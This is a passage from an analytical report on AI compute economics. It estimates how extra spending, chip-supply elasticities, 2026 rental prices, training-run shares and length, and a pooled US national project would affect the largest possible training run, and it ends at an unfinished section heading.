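President Donald Trump also compared his plans to the Manhattan Project in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. It did not provide a budget on the scale of the Manhattan Project's, and could not have, because only Congress can approve new spending.

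The government has also become an investor, taking a 9.9 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion of grants that it had promised but not yet paid, according to vedanjanam's *Financed Like Utilities*. Most of the grants came from the CHIPS Act, which Congress had passed three years earlier, and the delay shows that public money can arrive years after the law that provides it. The deal gave Intel its money sooner but did not increase the total that the government had promised.

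In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a cheaper form of support, a government guarantee to help finance AI infrastructure. She withdrew the suggestion after immediate criticism and said she had meant that government and industry should both play their part. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI companies. Brookings compares the idea of a guarantee with the first transcontinental railway, which private companies built with land grants and long-term loans from the US government.

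Later railway companies also needed a government guarantee when private money became scarce. The Franco-Prussian War disrupted European capital markets in 1870, and large investors such as the Rothschilds would then underwrite US railway bonds only with the government's backing, according to Fortune (2026). Congress would never have agreed to provide it. AI developers that depend on outside lenders could face the same problem if credit tightened.

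Private investors were still supplying most of the outside finance as of September 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. None of the federal measures described here gave AI compute close to 0.4 per cent of GDP.

A guarantee would probably be the government's fastest way to change that, once Congress had authorised it. It could work like Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's chips, but the US government could cover far more without risking its own survival. The government would pay only if borrowers defaulted. But factories would not deliver chips any sooner.

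## How much hardware a sudden rise in spending buys

A record share sale or a government guarantee can bring a developer money within months, but chip factories take much longer to raise output. Until they do, extra spending mostly raises chip prices and diverts chips from other buyers. A developer that spends ten times its planned budget therefore gets fewer than ten times the chips it planned to buy.

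### Why output is nearly fixed for a year

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. A process called advanced packaging joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package the chip about 8 weeks before it ships. A buyer who orders today can therefore get a chip within four months only if the supplier diverts one it was already making for another customer.

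By the same estimate, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts their share of packaging lower, at 80 to 85 per cent, after the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity during the year. By then the main bottleneck had moved to memory. All three HBM makers had sold nearly everything they could produce, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

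Chip designers can get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. But each chip needs all three inputs, so extra dies are of little use without more memory.

Output can be nearly fixed and still grow, because manufacturers had already planned large increases. They can't quickly exceed those plans, so the calculations below compare everything with the output, prices and purchases planned for the same year.

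### Two elasticities

The price elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. With a constant elasticity of 0.25, output is proportional to the price to the power 0.25, so doubling the price raises output by only 19 per cent (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19).

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the price halves the number of chips people buy, so their total spending stays the same. With a lower elasticity, purchases fall by less and total spending rises.

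The example uses a supply elasticity of 0.25, a demand elasticity of 1 for all other buyers, and a developer that had planned to buy 10 per cent of the year's chips. The two elasticities are assumed for illustration. The 10 per cent is roughly OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 10 to 15 per cent.

### One developer spends ten times its plan

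Set the planned price and the planned output both to 1. Let *s* be the developer's planned share, *B* the factor by which it raises its budget, *e* the supply elasticity and *p* the new price. Then:

- factories make pᵉ chips
- the developer buys sB / p
- the other buyers, whose total spending stays the same, buy (1 − s) / p

The price settles where purchases equal output, which gives:

**p = (1 − s + sB)^(1 / (1 + e))**

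With *s* = 0.1, *B* = 10 and *e* = 0.25, this is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67. The price rises by 67 per cent, so the developer gets 10 / 1.67, or about 6, times as many chips as it planned.

| Chips, per 100 planned | Plan | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 10 | 60 |
| All other buyers | 90 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 114 |

Of the developer's 50 extra chips, 36 come from other buyers and only 14 from higher production. Those buyers, including the developer's rivals, get 40 per cent fewer chips than they had planned to buy.

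If every buyer instead spends ten times as much, *s* = 1 in the same formula, because the buyers together are the whole market. The price rises to 10^0.8, or 6.3 times the planned level, while output rises to only 10^0.2, or 1.6 times. Buyers can't take chips from one another when they all raise spending equally, so they gain only the extra chips produced.

### How the answer depends on the assumptions

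When the other buyers' demand elasticity is not 1, the price has no simple formula, but it is easy to find by trial and error. Each row of the table changes only the named assumption, and all results are multiples of the plan.

| Assumption | Price | Developer's chips | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.7 | 6.0 | 1.1 |
| Supply elasticity of 0 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Supply elasticity of 1 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
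| Demand elasticity of 0.25 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 1.2 |
| Demand elasticity of 2 | 1.5 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Developer's share of 1% | 1.1 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| Developer's share of 16% | 2.0 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Other buyers double their budgets | 2.3 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

Supply elasticity matters much less when a single developer raises its spending than when the whole market does. Even if factories could not make any extra chips, the developer would still get more than five times its planned number by outbidding others. If the whole market spends ten times as much, it gets no extra chips at an elasticity of 0, and 3.2 times as many chips at an elasticity of 1.

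How much hardware the extra money buys depends heavily on the developer's size. A company with 1 per cent of the market can spend ten times its plan and barely raise the price, which helps explain how xAI could grow so quickly in 2024. OpenAI is in a worse position than the example assumes, because it has been growing faster than the market. Epoch AI estimates that it had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. If OpenAI's total quadruples in a year while the world's triples, OpenAI takes about 5 million of the 32 million added, or 16 per cent. At that share, spending ten times its plan would buy OpenAI about five times as many chips.

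The example assumes that the other buyers keep their budgets fixed, but companies that fear falling behind could raise theirs. If all the other buyers doubled their spending, the developer's tenfold budget would buy 4.4 times as many chips as it had planned to buy.

A smaller surge loses less to higher prices. If a developer doubles its planned budget, which is about what private finance might allow, the price of chips rises by 8 per cent and the developer gets 1.85 times as many as planned.

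### From purchases to the stock of chips

The largest run a developer could do depends on its whole stock of chips, not on one year's purchases. Suppose the developer starts the year with a stock of 1 and plans to quadruple it by buying 3 more. If it instead buys six times as many, or 18, it ends the year with 19, which is 4.75 times the 4 it had planned.

For a developer that plans to multiply its stock by *g* and buys *m* times the chips it had planned:

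**stock compared with plan = (1 + m × (g − 1)) / g**

The faster the developer had planned to grow, the closer the ratio of actual to planned stock is to *m*, because old chips make up less of the total. With planned growth of 2.6x instead of 4x, buying six times as many chips as planned gives a stock 4.1 times the planned size. At OpenAI's estimated share of purchases, where ten times the money buys only 4.9 times the chips, the stock would be 3.9 times the planned size. Doubling the budget would make it 1.6 times the planned size.

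Even ten times the spending would do little to increase the world's total stock of chips. If that stock was due to triple over the year and buyers got 1.6 times the planned number of new chips, the stock would end the year only 1.4 times as large as planned.

These figures hold only if every new chip is running by the end of the year. If only half of the extra chips were running by then, the developer in the example would have 2.9 times its planned stock instead of 4.7 times. The budget in these figures is money for new chips, so for a developer that rents, the tenfold rise has to be in what its suppliers spend on new chips for it.

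### How far prices rose in 2026

The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, according to Epoch AI, which thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By October 2026 it was 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. A 60 per cent rise from $1.70 gives $2.72, close to the $2.74 for actual transactions in mid-October that EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports from a separate index.

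The median advertised price among 34 providers was $3.53 an hour, almost 30 per cent above the transaction price, according to EconoTimes. SemiAnalysis explains that most providers negotiate their large contracts privately. They also tend to leave their posted prices unchanged for months and then change them in one step, as the cloud company Nebius did on 1 October. It raised its H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 and its prices for newer chips by 19 to 21 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

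Reports of larger rent increases need more caution because they disagree. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200, citing the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used figures from Ornn Data. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) cites the same firm and data but gives 54, 111 and 143 per cent. Its figures for all the chips run from 9 to 143 per cent, the same range Asianet Newsable gives for how far rents stood above a normal path of depreciation, so one of the articles has probably confused the two measures.

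A developer in a hurry pays much more than the average. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the yearly price of a megawatt of capacity at about $40 million on contracts of three to six months and $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. Large blocks of recent chips are also expensive. Google reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 of them, or about $11 per chip-hour. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* puts that at roughly twice the spot price.

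These prices allow a rough check on the example. In a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast put the cost of renting a gigawatt at $10 billion to $13 billion a year. At that price, OpenAI's planned $50 billion for 2026 would pay for about 4 to 5 gigawatts. Ten times that budget, $500 billion, would pay for 12.5 gigawatts at the short-term price of $40 billion per gigawatt. That is about three times as many gigawatts, or about half the sixfold increase in the example, and only if a single buyer could find 12.5 gigawatts without driving the short-term price up further.

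### Chip components, servers and data centres

Prices further up the supply chain have risen too. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of computer memory to be four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had increased, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Higher prices can therefore hold back supply for a time, at least when equipment prices rise before rents do.

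By late 2026, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro were asking for more money on orders they had already signed. Customers paid 25 to 30 per cent more than the agreed price, and sometimes 45 per cent more, according to people quoted in Al Bayan's *ارتفاع كبير في أسعار خوادم الذكاء الاصطناعي*. When a developer with a fixed budget signs such a contract, it does not know how many servers it will get.

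Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. With uncertainty in memory costs included, the ranges are 48 to 56 per cent and 60 to 67 per cent. Part of the increase comes from newer chips having more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. If memory prices doubled, component costs would rise by 63 per cent, but the price of a chip would rise by less because it also includes the designer's profit.

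A broader measure is the cost of a complete one-gigawatt data centre, which Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 at $38 billion. The estimate assumes a typical American hyperscaler that fills the site with Nvidia's GB200 servers. In October Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. $500 billion would pay for about 13 gigawatts at the lower price and 10 at the higher one. Huang may have had newer equipment in mind, so the difference may not all be a price rise.

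### What the evidence implies about the elasticities

The investment wave of 2023 seems to contradict the example. Spending on Nvidia's AI chips grew 4.6x and the computing power sold grew 5.8x, compared with about 1.7x and 2.5x in a more ordinary year. Buyers therefore spent 2.7 times as much as they would have with ordinary growth, and got about 2.3 times as much computing power. If the elasticity of supply is constant, it would have to be above 5 to produce this result, at least twenty times the elasticity in the example.

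Epoch AI estimates those sales partly from assumed prices, so its figures may hide some of the price increase that buyers faced. SemiAnalysis recalls a sharp rise in server prices during the same shortage. But supply was probably much more elastic then, because AI chips used a smaller share of factory capacity. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's share of the world's HBM rose from about 45 per cent at the start of 2024 to over 75 per cent by the end of 2025, so a spending surge in 2026 starts with far less room to increase supply.

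Evidence on the other buyers' demand is also indirect. SemiAnalysis calls demand for AI chips "relatively inelastic (for now)", because companies that use AI tools can gain five to ten times what the tools cost. But SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals between buyers and sellers, so it has a stake in the market. The trading firms' acceptance of higher prices on signed orders is better evidence, though only for a small group of wealthy buyers.

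The amount of AI work people wanted to do was rising at the same time as rents, so rising rents do not show that demand is inelastic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, is growing about 10x a year, while the world's capacity to supply them is growing about 3.4x. With that gap, prices would rise even if buyers were very sensitive to them. Epoch AI stresses that its demand estimates are highly uncertain. It also expects everyday users to switch to smaller, cheaper models, which would make demand more elastic than it looks today.

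Contracts make it harder to take chips from other buyers within a year. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September, and that AI developers were renewing their old contracts instead of releasing the chips. The Hindustan Times article reports that Meta considered giving some of its chips to Anthropic but decided against it for the time being. Alphabet's future purchase commitments stood at $924 billion at the end of September, according to Platformonomics. Those commitments also cover energy and other supplies, but many of the chips and buildings due in the next few years already have a buyer.

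Smaller companies are more likely to lose out. Cloud providers now often ask them to sign multi-year contracts and pay up to 30 per cent of the price in advance. One start-up that needed 120 chips for two months could not find a suitable contract. But such companies hold few chips, so a developer that wanted to take 36 per cent of the year's output from other buyers would have to take most of it from the hyperscalers.

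This suggests that six times the planned number of chips is optimistic for a large developer in the first year. If production did not increase and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, the price would be 2.4 times the planned level and the developer would get 4.2 times as many chips as planned.

### After one year and after three

Within a year, suppliers can shift logic production from phones to AI chips and get somewhat more output from existing production lines. Unfinished buildings and power connections also limit how many chips can run. Microsoft's late deliveries of October 2026 were a mild case, as the $5 billion it cut was only 3 per cent of its planned capital spending. Smaller companies have fared worse. Arcee, which develops open AI models, lost money and promised computing power when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule.

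Three years is long enough to build new production lines. TSMC could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2023, and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. This nearly fivefold increase ended the packaging shortage just as memory became the next bottleneck. Memory customers have reportedly offered to pay for new lines at SK Hynix, including the machines that print the chips' circuits.

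If time raised the supply elasticity from 0.25 to 1, a developer that kept up its tenfold spending could buy 7.3 times its planned number of chips a year. Logic production may prevent so large a response. Dwarkesh Podcast splits the threefold yearly growth of AI computing capacity into three factors:

- 1.4x from better chips
- 1.2x from new factories
- 1.8x from taking advanced wafers away from other products

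The third factor contributes more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and it will soon run out. AI already takes 60 per cent of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, and should take 86 per cent by the end of 2027. After that, taking every remaining wafer would add at most 16 per cent to AI's supply. New factories need the same circuit-printing machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, and according to a Dwarkesh Podcast essay, these will probably limit construction until at least 2030. The essay is an estimate that its author wrote in about two hours, but it suggests that the supply of logic chips could respond less to a spending surge in 2028 than to one in 2026.

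### If a state paid less than the market price

A government could avoid the higher price by ordering manufacturers to serve it first and at the price they charged before the surge. In the example, six times the planned number of chips would then cost six times the planned budget instead of ten. The other buyers would still share the same 54 chips and pay 67 per cent more. Total output would also stay the same, provided that manufacturers could sell the rest of their chips at the market price. The government would save 40 per cent at the manufacturers' expense.

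A buyer with a 10 per cent share of the planned output would have to take all of it to get ten times the chips this way. No other company would receive a chip that year unless the factories made more than planned. If the government capped the price for all buyers, manufacturers would also lose their reason to make the 14 extra chips per hundred that they would make at the higher price.

A government can also redirect the supply of chips without buying any. In December 2024 Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth roughly $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers. New American export controls then largely closed the Chinese market, and by the second half of 2025 the four US chip designers were using nearly all of the world's HBM supply.

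Political pressure in the United States has since come from industries that compete with AI for memory. In June 2026 trade associations for carmakers, medical device makers, telecoms companies and retailers asked the government to deal with the memory shortage, which they blamed on AI data centres, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. If the government took still more memory for AI, it would be acting against all of these industries.

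Low prices would do more harm over three years than over one. Memory makers build new production lines because they expect to sell at a profit, and a government that had forced down the price once might do so again. Some customers have offered to pay for new lines directly, which would raise output eventually, but not in the first year.

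## How much of the hardware can go into one training run

A developer can carry out a much larger training run without buying more chips, because most of the chips it already uses are doing other work. The largest data centre of December 2025 could have completed more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's every month, according to *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its research.

Without new hardware, a developer can give the run a larger share of its chips, let it run longer, or add chips from elsewhere. Adding them is pooling, which means bringing chips held by several owners, or used for several purposes, under one project. The size of the run is then:

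**training compute = chips in the pool × share given to the run × delivered speed per chip × time**

### How small a share final runs take

Before the run that produces a released model, the developer tests ideas at small scale, generates data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving users. The final runs of all the models it released cost only about $500 million. These figures rest on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter.

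Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong. They estimated the FLOP used in each released model's final training run, converted it to chip-hours at a plausible utilisation, and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour to get the cost.

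| Developer | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 per cent. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

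A company behind the frontier can copy what the leaders have found to work, so it should need fewer experiments and have more compute left for final runs. MiniMax fits this idea, but Z.ai does not. If the idea is right, a follower with sudden funding could put a larger share of its chips into one run than a leader could, but three companies are too few to tell.

All three figures are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently than a carefully prepared final run does.

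A training run can account for a small share of a company's compute spending for the year but a much larger share of its chips while the run lasts. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in the middle of 2024. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, or 6 per cent of OpenAI's compute spending that year. If OpenAI's capacity grew smoothly from 100,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents over the year, it had about 200,000 at the time, so the run occupied about a third of its chips. OpenAI therefore could not necessarily have made its largest run ten times larger by giving it the whole R&D budget.

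The spending share is lower mainly because the run lasted only a few months. An analyst who starts from the 6 per cent and lets the run take the whole budget has already assumed that it lasts all year, so multiplying again for longer training would count the same gain twice.

The largest runs may have taken a smaller share of the chips since then. Unofficial estimates for the biggest models of early 2026 are based on 200,000 H100s running for three months. That is about 12 per cent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

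About half of OpenAI's compute served users in 2025, so a training run that used every research chip would take about 50 per cent of the total. That is 1.5 times GPT-4.5's share and four times the share in the 2026 estimates. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion of its roughly $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses on training models, according to press reports that Epoch AI used, but the comparison is looser because that figure does not separate final runs from experiments.

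### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had far more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in what extra compute could achieve.

Until around September 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Researchers then found ways to train models to reason step by step. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because post-training had used so little compute to begin with.

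If GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could reach the same performance with about $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. These numbers are Epoch AI's illustration, and the saving varies by performance test.

This explains why OpenAI could manage with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more high-quality training problems than OpenAI had, and more experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. OpenAI was also short of time because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding.

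A much larger run would also have displaced a lot of other work. By Transformer's calculation, continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, which requires about 320,000 H100s for three months at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation. OpenAI started 2025 with about 400,000 H100-equivalents.

The experiments took a lot of compute. OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run took less. Extra money would have eased the shortage of chips for experiments but not of time, so a developer in the middle of such a change could still choose a smaller run even if its budget grew tenfold.

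Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary because, once post-training is as large as pretraining, tripling it takes about as much additional compute as tripling the whole run, and small increases in compute no longer bring the same gains. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but whether the prediction was right is not publicly known.

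### When a longer run stops paying

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) ask how long a developer should train if it wants the best result by a fixed date. A developer that starts later has less time to train but can get better chips for the same money.

Suppose the performance a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate *g*, which is the natural logarithm of its yearly growth factor. For a run of length *L*, a short delay *d* improves the chips by a fraction *g* × *d* and shortens the run by a fraction *d* / *L*. Delay is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the loss. The two are equal when:

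**L = 1 / g**

With *g* = 0.28 for hardware alone, the best run length is 3.6 years. The rate of algorithmic improvement also counts towards *g*, because a developer largely fixes its methods when the run begins. Budget growth counts too if the developer has to buy all its chips at the start. If it can add chips during the run, it has less reason to wait for a larger budget before starting.

The table compares the 2022 results with newer rates from Epoch AI, which estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and price-performance improves 1.35x a year. The 8.6-month figure comes directly from Epoch AI. The other figures in the last column come from the same formulas, assuming budgets grow 3x a year.

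| What keeps improving | Best length, 2022 rates | Best length, newer rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8.6 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget, all chips bought at the start | 6.5 months | 4.8 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget, chips added during the run | 10.2 months | 6.6 months |

The usual limit of about nine months is the 8.6-month estimate in this table, which has a 90 per cent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI leaves budgets out of this estimate because it thinks developers can add new chips during a run. But a growing budget still favours a later start, because many of the chips arrive late in the run. The developer therefore loses little by waiting and begins with better algorithms. On the newer rates, then, nine months looks slightly too long.

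The limit on run length isn't sharp. With hardware and algorithms improving at the newer rates, a run of either six months or a full year gives about 94 per cent of the best possible result. The model does rule out a run of several years.

Developers that rent their chips have a reason to train for even less time. They can wait until shortly before their deadline and rent many more chips for a few weeks, if that many are available. Sevilla and colleagues did not study this case closely, though OpenAI and Anthropic both rent most of their compute.

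A longer run also finishes later, which reduces the compute jump. If a developer trains for nine months instead of three on the same chips, it does three times as much computation. But the run ends six months later, when a trend of 4x a year has doubled the size of an ordinary frontier run. Relative to the trend when each run ends, the longer run is only 1.5 times as large as the shorter one. No other length does noticeably better than nine months, since the same formula with *g* = ln 4 gives a best length of 8.7 months.

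Developers have probably used part of this gain already. The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On the central estimate, a typical frontier run would already take about seven months in late 2026, so extending it would add almost nothing. If the largest runs still take three months, extending them would give the full 1.5x.

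### Chips that belong to somebody else

No developer used much more than a tenth of the AI computing power running worldwide at the end of 2025. The estimates below come from Epoch AI, and the shares assume a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
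| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | | 38% |

A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would have given the new company 1.7 times OpenAI's computing power. All five companies together had 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. Renting also gives a company more computing power, but the increase is smaller. Anthropic added up to 30 per cent to its capacity by renting Colossus 1.

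Google could give its laboratory DeepMind more chips without a partner. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, 2.5 times what DeepMind used. Giving DeepMind the rest would mean taking chips from Google's other services and from its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

A government could put more hardware into one training run than a single company could. If about 70 per cent of the world's AI chips are in the United States, the share Epoch AI assumes for spending, the country had about 11 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, or six times OpenAI's total. The government would have to deal with only a few owners, because five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, including much of what OpenAI and Anthropic rent.

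The legal basis for taking chips is less clear than the arithmetic. Berg and Ho suggest that a national project could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity from power plants near a data centre, but they do not discuss seizing chips that companies are already using. They calculate that enlarging a planned site in Abilene, Texas, to the size they envisage would take about 2 per cent of the state's generating capacity, while doing the same in Homer City, Pennsylvania, would take about 6 per cent. Congress let the act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953. To take chips, a president would probably have to rely on the act's remaining powers, such as priority orders, or ask Congress for a new law.

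### Epoch AI's national project, step by step

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out by the end of 2027 if it combined its AI chips in one project. They assumed ample money and political support, and estimated the number of chips in two ways.

1. **Budget.** NASA's peak share of GDP during the Apollo programme would be worth $244 billion a year. They spend it for three years, with 80 per cent going to hardware.
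2. **Chips from the budget.** An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar with 16-bit numbers, and they assume that this improves by 1.3x a year. The three budgets together buy about 17 million H100-equivalents.
3. **Chips from the sales trend.** They also extend the growth of Nvidia's revenue and take the American share of it. Without any extra money, this gives about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.
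4. **Power.** They calculate that the 27 million need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.
5. **The run.** All the chips train one model for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, with 8-bit numbers, which double their speed.

The 17 million chips give 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho write that the 27 million chips give about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but with the inputs from their first calculation, those chips give 1.9 × 10²⁹, close to the 2 × 10²⁹ they use as their main result.

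That result is about 500 times Grok 3, the largest model known when Berg and Ho wrote. Growth of 4x a year from July 2025 to the end of 2027 would have produced a factor of 32 anyway. Dividing 500 by 32 leaves a compute jump of about 16, which equals two more years of growth at that rate, the acceleration Berg and Ho claim.

The jump is somewhat smaller from other starting points. It is about 9x, or 1.6 years of trend, when measured from Grok 3's release in February 2025, and about 13x, or 1.8 years, when measured against a 4x trend from GPT-4.

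Little of the jump comes from extra money. Berg and Ho estimate that if the chips were combined under one organisation and the largest run took its usual share of them, that run would be 4 to 5 times larger, which puts it about a year ahead of schedule. The remaining factor of 3 or 4 must then come mostly from using every chip to train a single model instead of doing other work.

Berg and Ho acknowledge several weaknesses in their calculation. A war over Taiwan might lead to a national project, but it would also cut off the supply of chips. The calculation ignores the rise in chip prices that extra demand would cause, and it leaves out the time a developer needs for trial runs before a run of unprecedented size. They do not predict that a national project will happen.

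### The estimate against the data of 2026

The chips arrived faster than Berg and Ho assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 would grow to about 42 million by the end of 2026, with about 29 million of them in the United States, so the 27 million would be there a year early. Part of the difference is that Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equal to 2 million H100s.

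Their power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is too low because they multiplied by the 40 per cent utilisation, as if a chip doing 40 per cent of its peak arithmetic drew only 40 per cent of its peak power. Chips still use electricity while they wait for data, and a site has to be able to supply them at full load. Without that multiplication, their inputs give 18.5 gigawatts.

Figures from real data centres support the same conclusion. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that those 15 million needed over 10 gigawatts, so 27 million would need at least 18. Epoch AI's summary lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts. At that ratio, 27 million would need about 42 gigawatts.

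This rules out a single site of that size by the end of 2027, but not the project. Chips that are already running have power at their current sites. If a government used them there, the difficulty would be connecting the sites for one training run rather than supplying power.

A 100-day run on the 29 million chips available at the end of 2026 would again reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, this time by April 2027. That would be about 35 times the 4x-per-year trend from GPT-4, or 2.6 years ahead of it. This is an upper limit, because the run would use every AI chip in the country and leave none for other work.

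### Linking the sites and the chips

A run on 27 million H100-equivalents would have to use many sites at once. The largest known data centre in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000, and Epoch AI expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July. The largest site planned for January 2028, Meta's Hyperion, would have 3.7 million, so the run would need about seven sites of that size.

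Developers already train across clusters. OpenAI could not find enough compute for GPT-4.5 in one cluster. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the company "had to go to multicluster training".

The simplest way to train a model across several sites is to keep a full copy at each site, train each copy on different data, and regularly combine the changes. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, every site must send about two terabytes each time, and chips may sit idle during the exchange. The sites can combine their changes less often, but then the copies become more different from one another and training may work less well.

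In October 2025 Sevilla and Troynikov described, as an untested illustration, a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's list of its work. They expected developers to build sites of several gigawatts before training this way. At 670 watts per H100-equivalent, the average from The Decoder's figures, such a run would use about 15 million H100-equivalents, a little over half the number in the national project.

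Combining different kinds of chip in one training run is harder than combining chips at different sites. A pool of all American AI chips would include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which need different software and run at different speeds. If the chips have to synchronize at every step, the slowest ones limit the speed of the whole run. A project would probably train on one or two kinds and move other work, such as serving users, to the rest. It could then use most of the pool, but only after rewriting a lot of software, and the training run would be smaller than the pool's total in H100-equivalents suggests.

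### Breakdowns, trial runs and customers

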